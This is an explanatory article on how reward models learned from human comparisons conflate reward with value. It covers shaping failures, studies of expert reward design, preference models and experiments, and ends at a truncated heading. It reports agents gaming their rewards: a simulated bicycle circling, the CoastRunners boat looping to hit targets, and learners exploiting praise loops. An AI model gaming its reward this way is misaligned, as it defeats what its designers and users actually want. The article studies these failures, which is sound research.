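# Learning reward functions from human data: how reward and value become conflated

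## Reward, value and why reward functions are learned from people

Reinforcement learning trains an AI agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number for what it did, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The rule that produces the numbers is the reward function. Training uses no other description of the task, so the agent learns to do what the rule rewards, whether or not its designers intended it. For most tasks worth automating, nobody knows how to write such a rule, so developers often estimate one from human judgements. They show people samples of behaviour, ask which is better, and fit a model to the answers.

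People judge behaviour partly by where they expect it to lead. A reward model that learns from their judgements can therefore reward an agent for reaching promising situations, as if these were goals in themselves. Researchers call this error the conflation of reward and value, where "value" means expected future reward.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, illustrate the problem with Alice, whose AI assistant learns her likes and dislikes by watching what she chooses. When Alice can have ice cream or vegetables, she chooses vegetables. She may enjoy them more, or she may not be able to stand them but eat them because she wants to be healthy and believes they help. The assistant sees the same choice either way, but it should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them and look for a healthier kind of ice cream if she would rather have that.

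A terminal goal is something a person wants for itself, and an instrumental goal is something they want because it leads to a terminal goal. If Alice dislikes vegetables but eats them for her health, health is her terminal goal and eating vegetables is instrumental. Until circumstances change, for instance when a healthy ice cream appears on the menu, her choices will look just like those of someone who likes vegetables.

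### Reward and value in a corridor and in chess

Ends and means have counterparts in the mathematics of reinforcement learning, which a small example can illustrate. A robot moves along a corridor, a single row of cells with a charging dock at one end. This example simplifies a grid that Knox uses for the same purpose in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. The robot's current cell is the *state*. Its *actions* are to step towards the dock, step away from it, or wait. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always step towards the dock".

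The *reward function*, written r, gives each state or action a number for how good it is in itself. In the corridor, every action earns −1 until the robot docks. The *return* is the sum of rewards over a stretch of behaviour, so a robot that starts three cells from the dock has a return of −3 if it goes straight there and −9 if it takes nine actions. The policy with the highest return docks soonest, as the robot's owner wants.

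The *value* of a state, V, is the total reward to expect from that state onward, given how the agent will act. Under the best policy, a cell three steps from the dock has a value of −3 and a cell one step away has a value of −1. Under a policy that wanders at random, both numbers would be lower, because the robot would take longer to arrive. The *advantage* of an action, A, is how much better or worse that action is than the policy's usual choice in the same state. When every action has a certain outcome,

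$$A(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s),$$

where $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the state that follows. Take the robot three cells out, with values from the best policy. Stepping towards the dock has an advantage of −1 − 2 + 3 = 0. Waiting comes to −1 − 3 + 3 = −1, and stepping away to −1 − 4 + 3 = −2. Measured against the best policy, no action ever scores above zero.

Some textbooks attach rewards only to states, some shrink later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1, and some use the average reward per step. These differences don't affect the main point that every cell of the corridor has the same reward but a different value. A one-step clip of the robot moving towards the dock and one of it moving away both contain a reward of −1. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) considers a similar robot on its way to a treasure, and expects people to choose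 the clip in which the robot approaches the treasure, even though it doesn't reach the treasure in either clip.

Ends and means are easy to separate in chess. Leaving draws aside, Van Roy assigns a reward of 1 to a winning position, −1 to a losing one and 0 to every other, so the value of a position is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. A player cares about the queen only as far as it helps to win, and losing it lowers the value of the position without changing the reward. A blunder that cuts the chance of winning from 75% to 25% moves the value from 0.5 to −0.5, while the reward stays at 0. Suppose a designer who knows how much queens matter adds a reward of 0.05 for every move that ends with the queen still on the board. Twenty aimless moves with a safe queen would then earn as much reward as winning the game.

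### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

Few tasks have rules that define the goal. Van Roy points out that more complex domains may have infinitely many states, and that specifying a reward for each would take too much time and thought. Designers instead use a formula that combines a few measurable quantities, and they must decide how much weight to give each one.

Driving shows how awkward that decision is. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the car. Passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators all have a stake in how these are weighted, and the reward function must combine them into a single number. Most people can easily rank a safe arrival above staying parked, and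 staying parked above a crash, but numbers that respect this ranking can still be badly off. In an example from Knox's lectures, arriving earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and crashing earns −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten then has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the return for leaving it parked.

Learning speed is also a problem. A reward given only for the final outcome is sparse, so an agent that starts out acting more or less at random seldom receives it and, when it does, has little to indicate which of its actions helped. Discounting, which most practical algorithms use, makes this worse. In Knox's example of a car that acts ten times a second with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 23 seconds away counts for a tenth of its size, and one 46 seconds away for a hundredth. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports the same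 difficulty with the same discount factor. Far from the goal, the incentive to arrive early fades, and a dense reward, given along the way, has to supply the learning signal.

So designers reward progress. This is called reward shaping, which means adding reward to guide learning on top of the reward that defines the task. It often works, but it also produced two of the best-known failures in the field.

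Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Their first reward function included a bonus for heading towards the goal, with no matching penalty for heading in the opposite direction. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and losing nothing on the rest. Marklund and colleagues describe the bicycle as circling its goal, but according to the original passage, quoted in Klassen's (2016) slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, it circled its starting point and so made no lasting progress.

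Klassen illustrates the problem with a simple numerical example. Every move subtracts 1 from the agent's reward, and reaching the goal adds 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A forward move now earns 2 and a backward move −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back, and it can repeat this indefinitely. After about a hundred repetitions, it has earned more than the reward for reaching the goal. Subtracting the 3 again on every backward move removes this gain, which is the idea behind potential-based shaping. The reward function for the 2026 bicycle robot prevents the problem differently. The robot's maximum reward per step is higher for standing at the goal than for driving, so arriving earlier always raises the return in a run of fixed length.

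The other famous failure comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most human players take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), researchers trained an agent on the score, assuming that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players. The game's makers, not OpenAI, had designed this reward for people who already knew that they were in a race, and for them the targets were a fair measure of progress.

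DeepMind (2020) uses the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies an objective as literally stated without achieving the intended outcome, and had collected around 60 examples by then. The category is much broader than conflation, since it also includes agents that exploit simulator bugs or fool a camera. In the bicycle and boat examples, by contrast, the agents earned reward for actions that do lead to the goal when someone takes them on the way there.

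### How experts design rewards

Knox and colleagues provide more systematic evidence about reward design than the two accidents do. They reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to autonomous driving, and judged that 13 had shaped rewards and another two arguably did. The shaping rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, overtaking, not changing lanes, or steering straight. These are all tips on how to drive, and they are bad tips in some situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. In one of the papers, which used a racing game, the researchers themselves reported that their cars missed the best racing line partly because they always tried to stay in the middle of the track.

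Knox and colleagues then used the nine reward functions for which they had enough detail to compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Under seven of the nine, the crash had the higher return. Knox's lectures show how this can happen with a reward of 1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a collision, so that driving four stretches and then crashing gives a return of 3, while staying parked gives 0.

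The two functions that passed this test did poorly on the next, which measures how often a car can crash before parking earns more reward than driving. One of the published functions in Knox's lectures gives 1 for getting across an intersection, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each time step. Ignoring the time penalty, ten successful crossings offset one crash. Even under the strictest of the nine functions, a policy would still score higher than parking if it crashed at 2,000 times the rate roughly estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

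That comparison is a little unfair to some of the papers, since a racing game, for example, has no reason to meet real-world safety standards. Knox and colleagues also discuss a practical defence of lenient penalties, which is that an agent that cannot yet drive may correctly learn to stay put, and never improve, if each collision is penalised heavily. They reply that a designer can start with a light penalty and raise it as the agent gets better, as long as the true reward, with its full penalty, is written down somewhere. None of the eight papers with shaped rewards that they studied most closely described the true reward separately from the shaped one.

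Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained an agent, looked at what it did, adjusted the reward and repeated the process. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues found that this practice was widespread, with 92% of the 24 expert practitioners they surveyed having designed their latest reward function that way. They also watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students at American research universities, design a reward in a one-hour session.

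In the toy task, an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, that it spends not hungry. Participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Rewarding the agent only for not being hungry would have matched the score exactly, and every available learning algorithm could learn from that reward, but 97% of participants shaped their rewards. 53% submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task, meaning that for at least some placements of the food and water, the best policy under their reward was a poor policy by the score.

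One participant gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, the best condition, and −1 to being both, the worst. Being free of thirst seemed better than being free of hunger, so "hungry but not thirsty" got 0.3 and "thirsty but not hungry" got −0.35. Each number is a sensible grade for the condition it describes, but the best policy under all four is to stand at the water and drink forever. Constant drinking earns about 0.3 per step. When food and water are nine steps apart, a round trip that goes well averages about 0.13 per step, from perhaps ten steps of eating at 1, nine steps back at −1 while hungry and thirsty, and nine steps out again at 0.3.

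In this task, quenching thirst matters only because it allows the agent to eat. The participant had rewarded the agent for it by considering how good it is to be in each state, as 83% of participants did in some form. Only 30% remarked on how rewards add up over time. People who judged states this way were conflating reward with value in the reward functions they wrote by hand, even though they knew how the algorithms work and had the true score available.

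Trial and error did not fix the designs either. Of 22 participants who tried several reward functions and ended with one that was valid in at least the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded another that did markedly better with at least one standard learning algorithm. One of them went from a function that scored about 138,000 over training with a common algorithm to one that scored about 1,000. The study used a single toy problem and most participants were students, so the exact percentages probably don't carry over to industrial teams. But real tasks have far more than four numbers to set, and usually no exact score to check them against.

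Standard textbooks warn against all of this. In their introduction to reinforcement learning, the usual starting point, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers to reward what they want achieved, not how to achieve it, because an agent rewarded for subgoals may find a way to reach them without reaching the real goal. Booth and colleagues note in passing that Sutton and Barto depart from this advice in the same book, where they give one agent a bonus that encourages it to explore.

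There has been little progress on checking reward functions. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, found no comprehensive validation method apart from the manual checks of Knox and colleagues, and considered some of those impractical in such a complex domain. Researchers still write rewards by hand. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) reward simulated cars for reaching waypoints and staying near the centre of the road, and penalise collisions. They draw most of the weights at random during training and give them to the agent as inputs. This avoids fixing one trade-off in advance, but someone still has to choose the weights when the car drives. Their design follows an earlier system, and they could not be sure they had copied it correctly because the article describing that system is inconsistent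 about the reward at stop lines.

### Learning the reward from people

OpenAI's account of the boat ends with possible remedies, including learning from demonstrations and from human feedback. OpenAI thought that a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling. Human feedback is attractive because someone who could never put a number on passenger comfort can still watch two drives and say which was better. Knox and colleagues likewise observe that people struggle to score behaviour consistently but sometimes find it easy to judge which of two behaviours is better.

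Developers learn a reward function from people in three steps. First, they collect human data, usually comparisons, in which a person sees two short pieces of behaviour, or *segments*, and picks one. The data can also be ratings, or demonstrations in which a person performs the task. Next, developers fit a *reward model*, written r̂, an estimate of the true reward r. They use a formula that links rewards to choices, and adjust the model until the behaviour people chose tends to receive a higher total reward than the behaviour they rejected. Finally, they train a policy by reinforcement learning, using r̂ for the rewards. The agent can then produce far more behaviour than any person could review, and r̂ supplies the reward for all of it, so training pushes the policy towards whatever r̂ gets wrong.

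*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how this works for language models. Developers begin with a model that has already learned from human-written answers. Because these answers are expensive to collect, and qualities like tone or harmlessness are hard to capture in a single correct answer, developers then ask people to compare answers written by models. The reward model is typically a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number. In the last step, a penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from the starting model, since otherwise it may exploit weaknesses in r̂ instead of giving better answers.

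This is also where learned rewards matter most in 2026. Liu and colleagues call the pipeline the standard framework for aligning large language models with human preferences. These models hold conversations, summarise documents, write code and reason through problems. In some variants of the pipeline, developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. In others, an AI system makes the comparisons. For tasks where a program can check the answer, such as much of mathematics, developers can use the result as the reward instead of modelling human opinion. In driving and robotics, researchers still often write the reward themselves, as the 2026 papers on self-play and the bicycle robot show.

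Learning r̂ from people spares designers from choosing weights, but r̂ can still confuse means with ends because the people who supply the judgements also think about consequences. A learned reward conflates reward with value when it credits a state with the future reward that people expect to follow from it, as though the state itself delivered that reward. An agent trained on such an r̂ can then score well by reaching promising states and staying there, without ever obtaining the reward that people expected to follow.

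Reward models have other faults that need different treatment. Many give higher scores to long answers, or to answers that agree with the user. Liu and colleagues give an example in which someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, which was more accurate and also much longer. A reward model trained on many such pairs may learn to reward length, even though nobody wanted a longer answer and the length did not make it right. In conflation, by contrast, the thing that earns the misplaced reward does help, and the person who preferred it may have judged well.

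Two further problems are easy to mistake for conflation. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit the same human data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. Conflation can occur even when only one reward function fits, if the formula used to fit it misdescribes how people choose. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that a reward model can have a low error on the data and still produce a bad policy, mainly because training leads the policy into situations that the data hardly covered. A conflated reward can be wrong even about situations that the data covered thoroughly. For example, Alice's assistant could watch her turn down ordinary ice cream a thousand times and still not know whether she likes vegetables.

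## What people respond to when they judge behaviour

Marklund and colleagues point out that a choice between two cars may depend on how well each will age. People may not think ahead like this when they watch and grade a few seconds of robot behaviour. Researchers have studied this by letting people reward and punish a learner directly, and by asking people to compare short clips.

### Praise and punishment

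When people train an agent directly, they watch it and give positive or negative numerical feedback, which the agent uses as its reward without fitting a reward model. When ordinary people trained a simulated robot this way, they used feedback to judge what the robot had just done, but also to encourage what they wanted it to do next. They also gave more positive than negative feedback. For example, a trainer might reward a robot for turning towards a tool because they want it to use the tool next, but the algorithm treats the reward as feedback on the turn itself.

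This kind of foresight is one reason to involve people. Knox, Stone and Breazeal point out in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* that a person can predict the delayed outcome of a behaviour and give feedback immediately, so the agent doesn't have to wait for the outcome to learn whether it acted well.

If an agent adds up future feedback from a trainer who is already looking ahead, it in effect counts the future twice. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied how strongly an agent should discount future reward when that reward comes from a person. Their TAMER method avoids the question by leaving all the looking ahead to the trainer. A TAMER agent learns to predict the trainer's feedback and takes the action it predicts will get the highest immediate feedback.

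Knox and Stone used tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal, and found that agents had to discount human reward heavily to perform well. They attribute this to "positive circuits", which are loops of behaviour that earn more praise than blame. An agent can often find such a loop because trainers tend to give more positive feedback than negative. It can repeat the loop indefinitely, whereas reaching the goal ends the praise. Suppose the feedback around a loop averages 0.5 per step, and the step into the goal earns 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, circling forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, so the agent never finishes. With a discount factor of 0.3, circling is worth about 0.7, so the agent goes straight to the goal.

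Heavy discounting fixes the problem but makes the agent too short-sighted to plan beyond what its trainer has already foreseen. In some simple tasks, researchers instead removed the ending, so that reaching the goal no longer cut off the feedback. Agents then learned successfully even when they looked far ahead.

People might lean towards positive feedback just to be kind. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested how people expect a learner to interpret their feedback. They recruited 39 people online to train cartoon dogs on a grid of nine tiles. The dogs had to learn to walk from the bottom left corner to a house in the top right, going up the left side and along the top, and to keep off the four garden tiles. Each person watched 24 single moves, each by a different dog, which together covered every possible move. After each move, they gave feedback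 on a slider from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

Ho and colleagues then added up the feedback for a dog that walks up the left side, takes one step towards the house, turns down through the garden and comes back to where it started. Four of the six moves are correct for the tile the dog is on, and two are mistakes. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 participants. A dog that maximised its reward would therefore keep walking this loop through the flowers and never go into the house. Only one participant gave feedback suited to a reward-maximising dog.

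Most of the others followed one of two patterns. Seventeen people praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 rewarded almost any move onto a path tile, including moves away from the house, so a dog could earn treats by pacing back and forth. Most of this second group had mentioned getting to the house when describing the task beforehand, so they hadn't simply misunderstood it.

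In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. The researchers had scripted the dog to improve until it walked the route perfectly, and then, on the last day, to walk the loop through the garden. By then people had begun to reward correct steps less, as if weaning the dog off treats, but the loop still earned +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 people gave it a positive total.

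*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, a longer article by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, reanalyses the first experiment and adds new ones. It rules out the explanation that people thought dogs don't care about future treats. Of the 39 participants, 35 said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises, roughly what the loop offers, to nothing at all. Ho and colleagues also tested whether a slider that mixes treats with praise might have encouraged people to treat all the feedback as talk. They gave 40 more people a scale of purely physical feedback, from shocks to biscuits, and another 40 a purely verbal one. Participants produced exploitable loops at nearly the same rate, 36 of 40 with the physical scale and 35 of 40 with the verbal one. The bias persisted in further experiments where people trained algorithms that actually learned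 from their feedback. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards and punishments to tell the learner which actions are right, and expect the learner to understand them that way.

This is good evidence that feedback depends on where an action leads, but not that people report value itself. If participants had reported the change in value from one tile to the next, the loop would have totalled zero, because the dog ends where it began. If they had reported advantages measured against the best policy, the total would have been negative, because correct moves would score zero and the two mistakes would score below zero. The actual total was positive because people gave correct moves a positive score. The instructions also told participants to teach the dog to stay on the path, so a step along the path was partly a goal in itself. Some of the people who rewarded every path tile may have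 been enforcing that rule without thinking about the house.

### Three accounts of a comparison

When people compare two clips, they don't have to decide how much praise a correct move deserves, but if both clips stop partway through the task, people still have to decide what makes one better.

Researchers usually describe such a choice by giving each segment a score and turning the difference between the scores into a probability. If segment $\sigma_1$ has score $f(\sigma_1)$ and segment $\sigma_2$ has score $f(\sigma_2)$, then

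$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f(\sigma_1) - f(\sigma_2))}},$$

where the left side is the probability that the person prefers $\sigma_1$. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. This is a preference model, and the main disagreement is about what the score should be. Take a segment that starts in state $s_0$, ends in state $s_T$ and contains $T$ actions.

The standard score is the *partial return*, the sum of the rewards inside the segment:

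$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t).$$

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, attribute the popularity of the partial return model to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues. The model assumes that people judge a clip of behaviour only by what happens in it, so their beliefs about how the environment works don't affect their choice. It also implies that they give full credit for luck, and would approve of buying a lottery ticket whenever the clip showed a winning one.

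Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose *segment regret* instead. It measures how far the actions in the segment fall short of the best ones available, and the person prefers the segment with less of it:

$$f(\sigma) = -\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A^*(s_t, a_t),$$

where $A^*$ is the advantage measured against the best policy. When every action has a certain outcome, the values of the states in the middle cancel and leave

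$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_T)\Big).$$

This is the total reward that was possible from the starting state, minus both the reward the segment collected and the reward still possible from where it ends. The account assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is hard for non-experts. It also assumes that they judge the decision rather than the luck involved, so they would disapprove of a bad bet even if it won.

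The third score is the *bootstrapped return*, which Marklund and Van Roy favour:

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T).$$

The person adds up the rewards in the segment, then adds their own estimate of the reward that will follow from its last state. That estimate can be wrong, so this account also covers people with mistaken beliefs about the environment. Unlike segment regret, this score doesn't adjust for where the segment started. Knox and colleagues had considered a version that uses correct values, because people might well ignore the starting state.

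Knox and colleagues use two pictures to show how partial return differs from segment regret. The first is much like the pair of corridor clips, with two steps towards the goal in one clip and two steps the wrong way in the other. Both have a partial return of −2, so under the standard account people should choose between them at random. In one clip of the second picture, a car drives fast towards a brick wall, but the clip stops before it hits, so the rewards total 0. In the other, a car is about to crash but escapes with a scrape, so its rewards total slightly less than 0. The car heading for the wall therefore has the higher partial return. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers will prefer the car that got away, as both segment regret and bootstrapped return predict.

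The corridor robot, which loses 1 per step until it docks, also shows where segment regret and bootstrapped return differ. The scores below use correct values.

| Clip | Partial return | Segment regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts 4 cells out, takes two steps towards the dock | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| Starts 4 cells out, takes two steps away | −2 | 4 | −8 |
| Starts 2 cells out, steps away and then back | −2 | 2 | −4 |
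| Starts 8 cells out, takes two steps towards the dock | −2 | 0 | −8 |

When two clips start from the same cell, as the first two do, segment regret and bootstrapped return always rank them the same way. They rank the last two in opposite orders. A person who judges by regret prefers the robot that heads straight for the dock from far away, while a person who judges by bootstrapped return prefers the robot that dithers close to it. Partial return is the same for all four clips.

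### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues used a delivery game to test these ideas on people. A van moves one cell at a time around a ten-by-ten grid. The trip ends with a reward of 50 if the van reaches the destination, or −50 if it hits a sheep. Each move gives −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick. Some cells hold a coin, which adds 1, or a roadblock, which subtracts 1. Coins stay in place after the van collects them, but a coin can only cancel the −1 for road, so driving back and forth over one earns nothing.

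The researchers hired workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers first learned the rules, with every reward given in dollars, and drove the van themselves on practice maps. Then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, mostly three moves long, and answered "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". Of 143 people, the researchers excluded 58 who did badly on a test of the rules and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 50 people and 1,812 usable answers.

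Knox and colleagues first compared pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, so only the change in value from start to finish could separate them. People still tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. This is the study's most direct evidence that people respond to more than the rewards inside a clip.

They then measured how well each score predicted answers they had held back from fitting, using the average negative log-probability of the answers, where lower is better. Guessing 50% every time gives 0.693. Partial return scored 0.620 and segment regret 0.573. Regret did better, but neither did especially well. On average, partial return gave the answers people chose a probability of roughly 54%, and regret gave them roughly 56%. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because people sometimes answered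 "same", and no model of this kind can beat 0.693 on those answers.

A more flexible model did better than either, at 0.548. It used separate weights, fitted from the data, for the value of the starting state, the partial return and the value of the final state. The table scales the weights so that the one on partial return is 1.

| | Value of starting state | Partial return | Value of final state |
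|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Segment regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bootstrapped return | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to people's answers | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

The weight of 0.94 matters most for conflation because it means that a dollar the van could still earn after the clip ended influenced people almost as much as a dollar it earned during the clip. Knox and colleagues correctly note that the fitted weights are closer to regret than to partial return, but the weights are about as close to bootstrapped return as to regret. People seem to have adjusted for the starting position about half as much as regret requires. The data are therefore strong evidence against partial return as a description of these people, but much weaker evidence for choosing between regret and bootstrapped return.

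### What the policies did

Better prediction matters in practice only if it leads to better behaviour. Knox and colleagues fitted a reward model to the workers' answers twice, once assuming that people judge by partial return and once assuming that they judge by regret. They computed the best policy for each reward model and scored that policy by the game's true rewards. On their scale, random driving gets 0 and perfect driving gets 1, and they counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal.

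With about 180 answers or more, both assumptions always produced near-optimal driving, although the policy from the regret model was nearly always slightly better. With roughly 18 to 90 answers, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often. On this evidence, using the wrong preference model made learning less data-efficient but did little harm when a couple of hundred comparisons were available.

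Partial return did worse at first. With only the first batch of answers, the policies from the partial return model were always worse than random driving, while those from the regret model were always near-optimal. The partial return model did badly because both clips in a pair always contained the same number of moves before any ending, so adding the same amount to the reward for every move raised both partial returns equally. The answers were therefore as consistent with a reward of +1 per move as with −1, and if each move earns +1, the best policy is never to arrive. Knox and colleagues collected a second batch specifically to help the partial return model, including pairs in which one trip ended sooner than the other.

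Neither the early failures nor the good results with more data show how harmful it is to mistake value for reward. Much of the damage in the early failures may have come from this missing constant. The good results came from a reward model with only six weights to fit, which limited its capacity to reward the van just for being near the destination. The large neural networks used as reward models elsewhere have far more capacity to do that.

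### How far the evidence reaches

The workers in the delivery experiment had unusual help in predicting what would happen to the van. The researchers had taught them the exact reward for everything on the map and told them that the aim was to maximise the van's profit, which encourages people to think about the whole trip. The workers could also see where the destination and the sheep were, so they could foresee much of the route. Someone comparing two half-finished computer programs has neither advantage. They may forecast badly, or they may not forecast at all and judge only the code written so far. In the second case, partial return would describe their judgements better than it described the workers'.

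The game's design worked against regret, which assumes that people can recognise the best moves. Knox and colleagues had made bad driving easy to spot but the best route hard to find from most cells. Regret still predicted people's answers better than partial return did. However, the researchers also deliberately included many pairs on which the two accounts disagree. This helps to tell the accounts apart, but it means that the gap between 0.620 and 0.573 isn't an estimate of how much the choice of account would matter for an ordinary set of comparisons.

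The study has two larger gaps. Nothing in the delivery game is random, so the answers can't show whether people forgive a good decision that turns out badly. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or its outcome, depending on their training and how the question is put, and later experiments have tried to influence which one they judge. The study also didn't ask the workers what they expected to happen. Its analysis uses the correct values, which the researchers computed from the rules of the game. If the workers' forecasts differed from these, the weight of 0.94 only approximates how much those forecasts counted.

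A more recent study, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026), uses data from 120 people who supervised a physical robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. They were given no table of rewards, and they could stop the arm at any moment and show it a better movement. The analysis covers 876 of these corrections. Wang tested whether people step in as the robot's behaviour gets steadily worse in their eyes, by fitting a score that falls from each moment to the next until the person intervenes.

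That score helped to predict when someone was about to step in. In Wang's tuning runs, forecasts based on it were off by an average of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.12 to 1.18 seconds for scores learned only from the movements that people substituted. When Wang shuffled the order of the recent scores, the forecasts got worse for five of the six models tested, so the trend in the scores carried information beyond their values. The models that used the falling score predicted the timing about as well for people whose corrections were not used in the fitting.

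These results come from a task much closer to real use than a grid, and they fit the idea that people watch where behaviour is heading. But they can't separate reward from value. Wang calls the fitted score a value function, but it combines progress on the task with features such as how consistent the arm's motion is and how easily an onlooker can tell its goal. A person who stopped the arm may have foreseen that it would put the object in the wrong place, or may have disliked the way it was moving.

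## How fitting a reward model turns expected future reward into reward

If people choose between clips partly by what they expect to happen afterwards, their choices reflect expected future reward as well as the reward in the clips. The standard way of fitting a reward model has no separate term for expected future reward, so it gets included in the fitted reward. In the simplest case, the reward model equals the value function.

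### The standard method

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari game players with the method that most later work follows. A person compares pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a neural network that computes r̂ trains on all the answers so far. The policy trains on r̂ during this process. The person can answer that one clip is better, that both are equally good, or that the two can't be compared. The researchers leave out the pairs that the person can't compare.

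The network gives each step of a clip a number, and the clip's total is the sum of these numbers. The partial return model, with r̂ in place of r, turns the totals of two clips into $\hat P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2)$, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip. If the first total is higher by x, this probability is logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to Elo chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

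Training then adjusts r̂ to make the answers people actually gave as probable as possible, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \Big[\mu_1 \ln \hat P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) + \mu_2 \ln \hat P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1)\Big].$$

Here $\mu_1$ is 1 if the person chose the first clip and 0 if they chose the second, $\mu_2$ is the reverse, and both are 0.5 if the person called the clips equal. If the model gives the clip the person chose a probability of 88%, the loss is 0.13. If it gives that clip 12%, the loss is 2.13. Nobody judges the reward of a single step, and the loss depends only on the total reward the model predicts for each clip.

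Christiano and colleagues also included a 10% chance that a person answers at random. That accounts for occasional slips but not for a person who consistently looks ahead, and nothing else in the formula does either. *SP3O* (2026), which proposes a preference model somewhere between partial return and segment regret, points out that most existing work still scores a clip only by the reward inside it.

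### One comparison in a corridor

In a simple example, a robot moves along a corridor with four cells, numbered 0 to 3, and the goal at cell 3. The true reward is −1 for each step the robot spends in cells 0, 1 or 2, and 0 for each step at the goal. The robot can move left, stay or move right, and once it reaches the goal it remains there. Under the best policy, the values of the four cells are −3, −2, −1 and 0.

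A person compares two one-step clips that start in cell 1. The robot moves right to cell 2 in the first clip and left to cell 0 in the second. If the person judges by bootstrapped return, the clips score −1 − 1 = −2 and −1 − 3 = −4, so the person picks the first with probability logistic(2), or about 0.88.

The reward model scores the same clips as r̂(1) + r̂(2) and r̂(1) + r̂(0). Cell 1 appears in both, so the prediction depends only on the gap r̂(2) − r̂(0). Suppose training starts from the true rewards. The gap is then 0, because neither cell is better in itself, so the model predicts 0.50 and the average loss is 0.69. Each training update changes the gap in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted shares of choices, initially 0.88 − 0.50 = 0.38, so the gap grows. It stops growing at 2, where the prediction reaches 0.88 and the average loss is 0.37. Training moves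 away from the correct reward function because it fits the data worse than the mistaken one.

From cell 1, the person prefers moving right to staying 73% of the time, so the learned reward for cell 2 is one point higher than for cell 1. The same comparison from cell 2 makes the goal's learned reward one point higher than cell 2's, a gap that happens to be correct. The learned rewards therefore rise by one point per cell, as the values do.

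### The general result

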